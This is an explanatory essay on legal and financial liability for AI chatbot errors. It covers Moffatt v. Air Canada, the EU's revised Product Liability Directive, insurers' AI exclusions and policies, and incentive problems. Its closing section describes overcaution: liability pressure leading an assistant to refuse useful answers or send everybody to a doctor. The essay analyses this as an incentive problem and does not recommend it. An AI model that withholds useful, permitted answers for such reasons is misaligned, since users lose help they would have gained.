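A disclaimer on a company's own website may not protect it. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Another page on the site said they couldn't, and the airline refused the refund.

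Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

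The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is a limited precedent. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The airline didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The airline's chatbot answered questions about its own fares, whereas a general-purpose assistant mostly answers questions about things its maker doesn't sell.

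The error in Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the airline's own page contradicted it, and the loss was the difference between two fares. A woman whose kidneys were damaged after she took ibuprofen would have to show that she had relied on the assistant, that the drug had caused the damage, and that the company had been careless. Carelessness is harder to show if the company tested its model thoroughly and the model still got her question wrong.

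### The EU's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and people can recover damages for psychological harm as well as for damaged property, according to the law firm Covington (2025). *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products covered. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability.

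Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after December 8. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

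The directive makes it easier to prove that something went wrong. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" because a product is technically complex, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. Disclosure could help the woman a good deal, since the company may have test results on drug questions that she could not get otherwise.

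In most countries, companies can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. An AI company might use this defence for a mistake that no test had revealed. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence, with an exception for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. The same wrong answer could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

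It is also unclear whether a wrong answer makes an assistant defective. The directive covers software but doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a health column didn't make the Austrian newspaper *Krone* a defective product. The column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. An AI company could argue that its assistant's answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the software produced the answer and is itself the product, and courts will have to decide.

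Advice that only costs somebody money, as Air Canada's did, falls outside the directive. People can still sue over it under national contract and negligence law, which the European Union left in place.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers could provide a more useful signal than a disclaimer or a lawsuit. An insurer that covers an AI system's errors has to estimate how often they will happen, and it loses money if its estimate is too low. An auditor who issues a certificate usually takes no such risk. If two similar businesses applied for the same cover and one had to pay five times as much, that would be some evidence that its assistant made more expensive mistakes.

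For now, some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims over generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drew up a broader exclusion. An exclusion that covers all AI systems doesn't show which of them are unreliable, and it suggests that insurers can't yet tell or don't want to pay to find out.

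Others sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. In Armilla's example, the policy could pay for losses caused by a chatbot's accuracy falling from 95% to 85%. This protects a business if its chatbot gets worse, but it doesn't protect a customer who receives one of the original 5% of wrong answers.

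Such policies are hard to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from. Car insurers can study millions of crashes, but rulings like the one against Air Canada are rare, and each new version of a model makes older evidence less relevant.

Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year and will rarely see more than 20, so $2 million will nearly always be enough. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, one fault could affect every one of them. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000, which would cost $100 million. The expected cost is $1 million either way, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve and will charge more for cover. A high premium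 might then show only that many businesses use the model.

Insurance can make people less careful too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which computer repair shops in Austria charged over 80% more when the customer mentioned insurance would cover the bill. In Athens, taxi drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer was paying, compared with 20% of others. A business whose insurer pays for its chatbot's mistakes may likewise spend less on preventing them, unless it must pay part of the cost itself or its premium rises after each claim.

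An assistant's users would seldom benefit from what insurers learn, because businesses buy the policies and customers don't normally see the premiums or exclusions. Businesses could publish them, and those with the lowest premiums would have the most reason to.

### When liability discourages useful answers

Heavy liability could also make assistants less useful. Dulleck and colleagues note that if customers can sue for insufficient treatment, sellers who are unsure of the diagnosis have a reason to provide too much. A doctor might order a scan the patient doesn't need, and an assistant might refuse to answer or send everybody to a doctor.

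Suppose a right answer is worth $20 to a user and a wrong one costs her $50. She is better off with an answer as long as its chance of being wrong is below about 29%. The company earns $1 from each answer and must pay her $50 for each error, so it will answer only if the chance of error is below 2%. It will refuse every question in between, even though users would gain from the answers, because it pays for all the harm its answers do and receives only a small part of the benefit.

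Charging more for a guaranteed answer would reduce the problem. At $5, the company would answer whenever the chance of error was below 10%. It could also offer the same answer for less without a guarantee, if the law allowed it. A user could tell from the missing guarantee that the answer carried a risk, and decide whether to take it.

Lawmakers could instead make companies pay only for careless errors. A company that tested its model properly could then answer harder questions without fear of being sued over each mistake. But if A and B were equally careful, neither would pay anything, even though B was wrong ten times as often. Customers would get more answers, but they could no longer use a company's willingness to accept liability to tell which one is more accurate.
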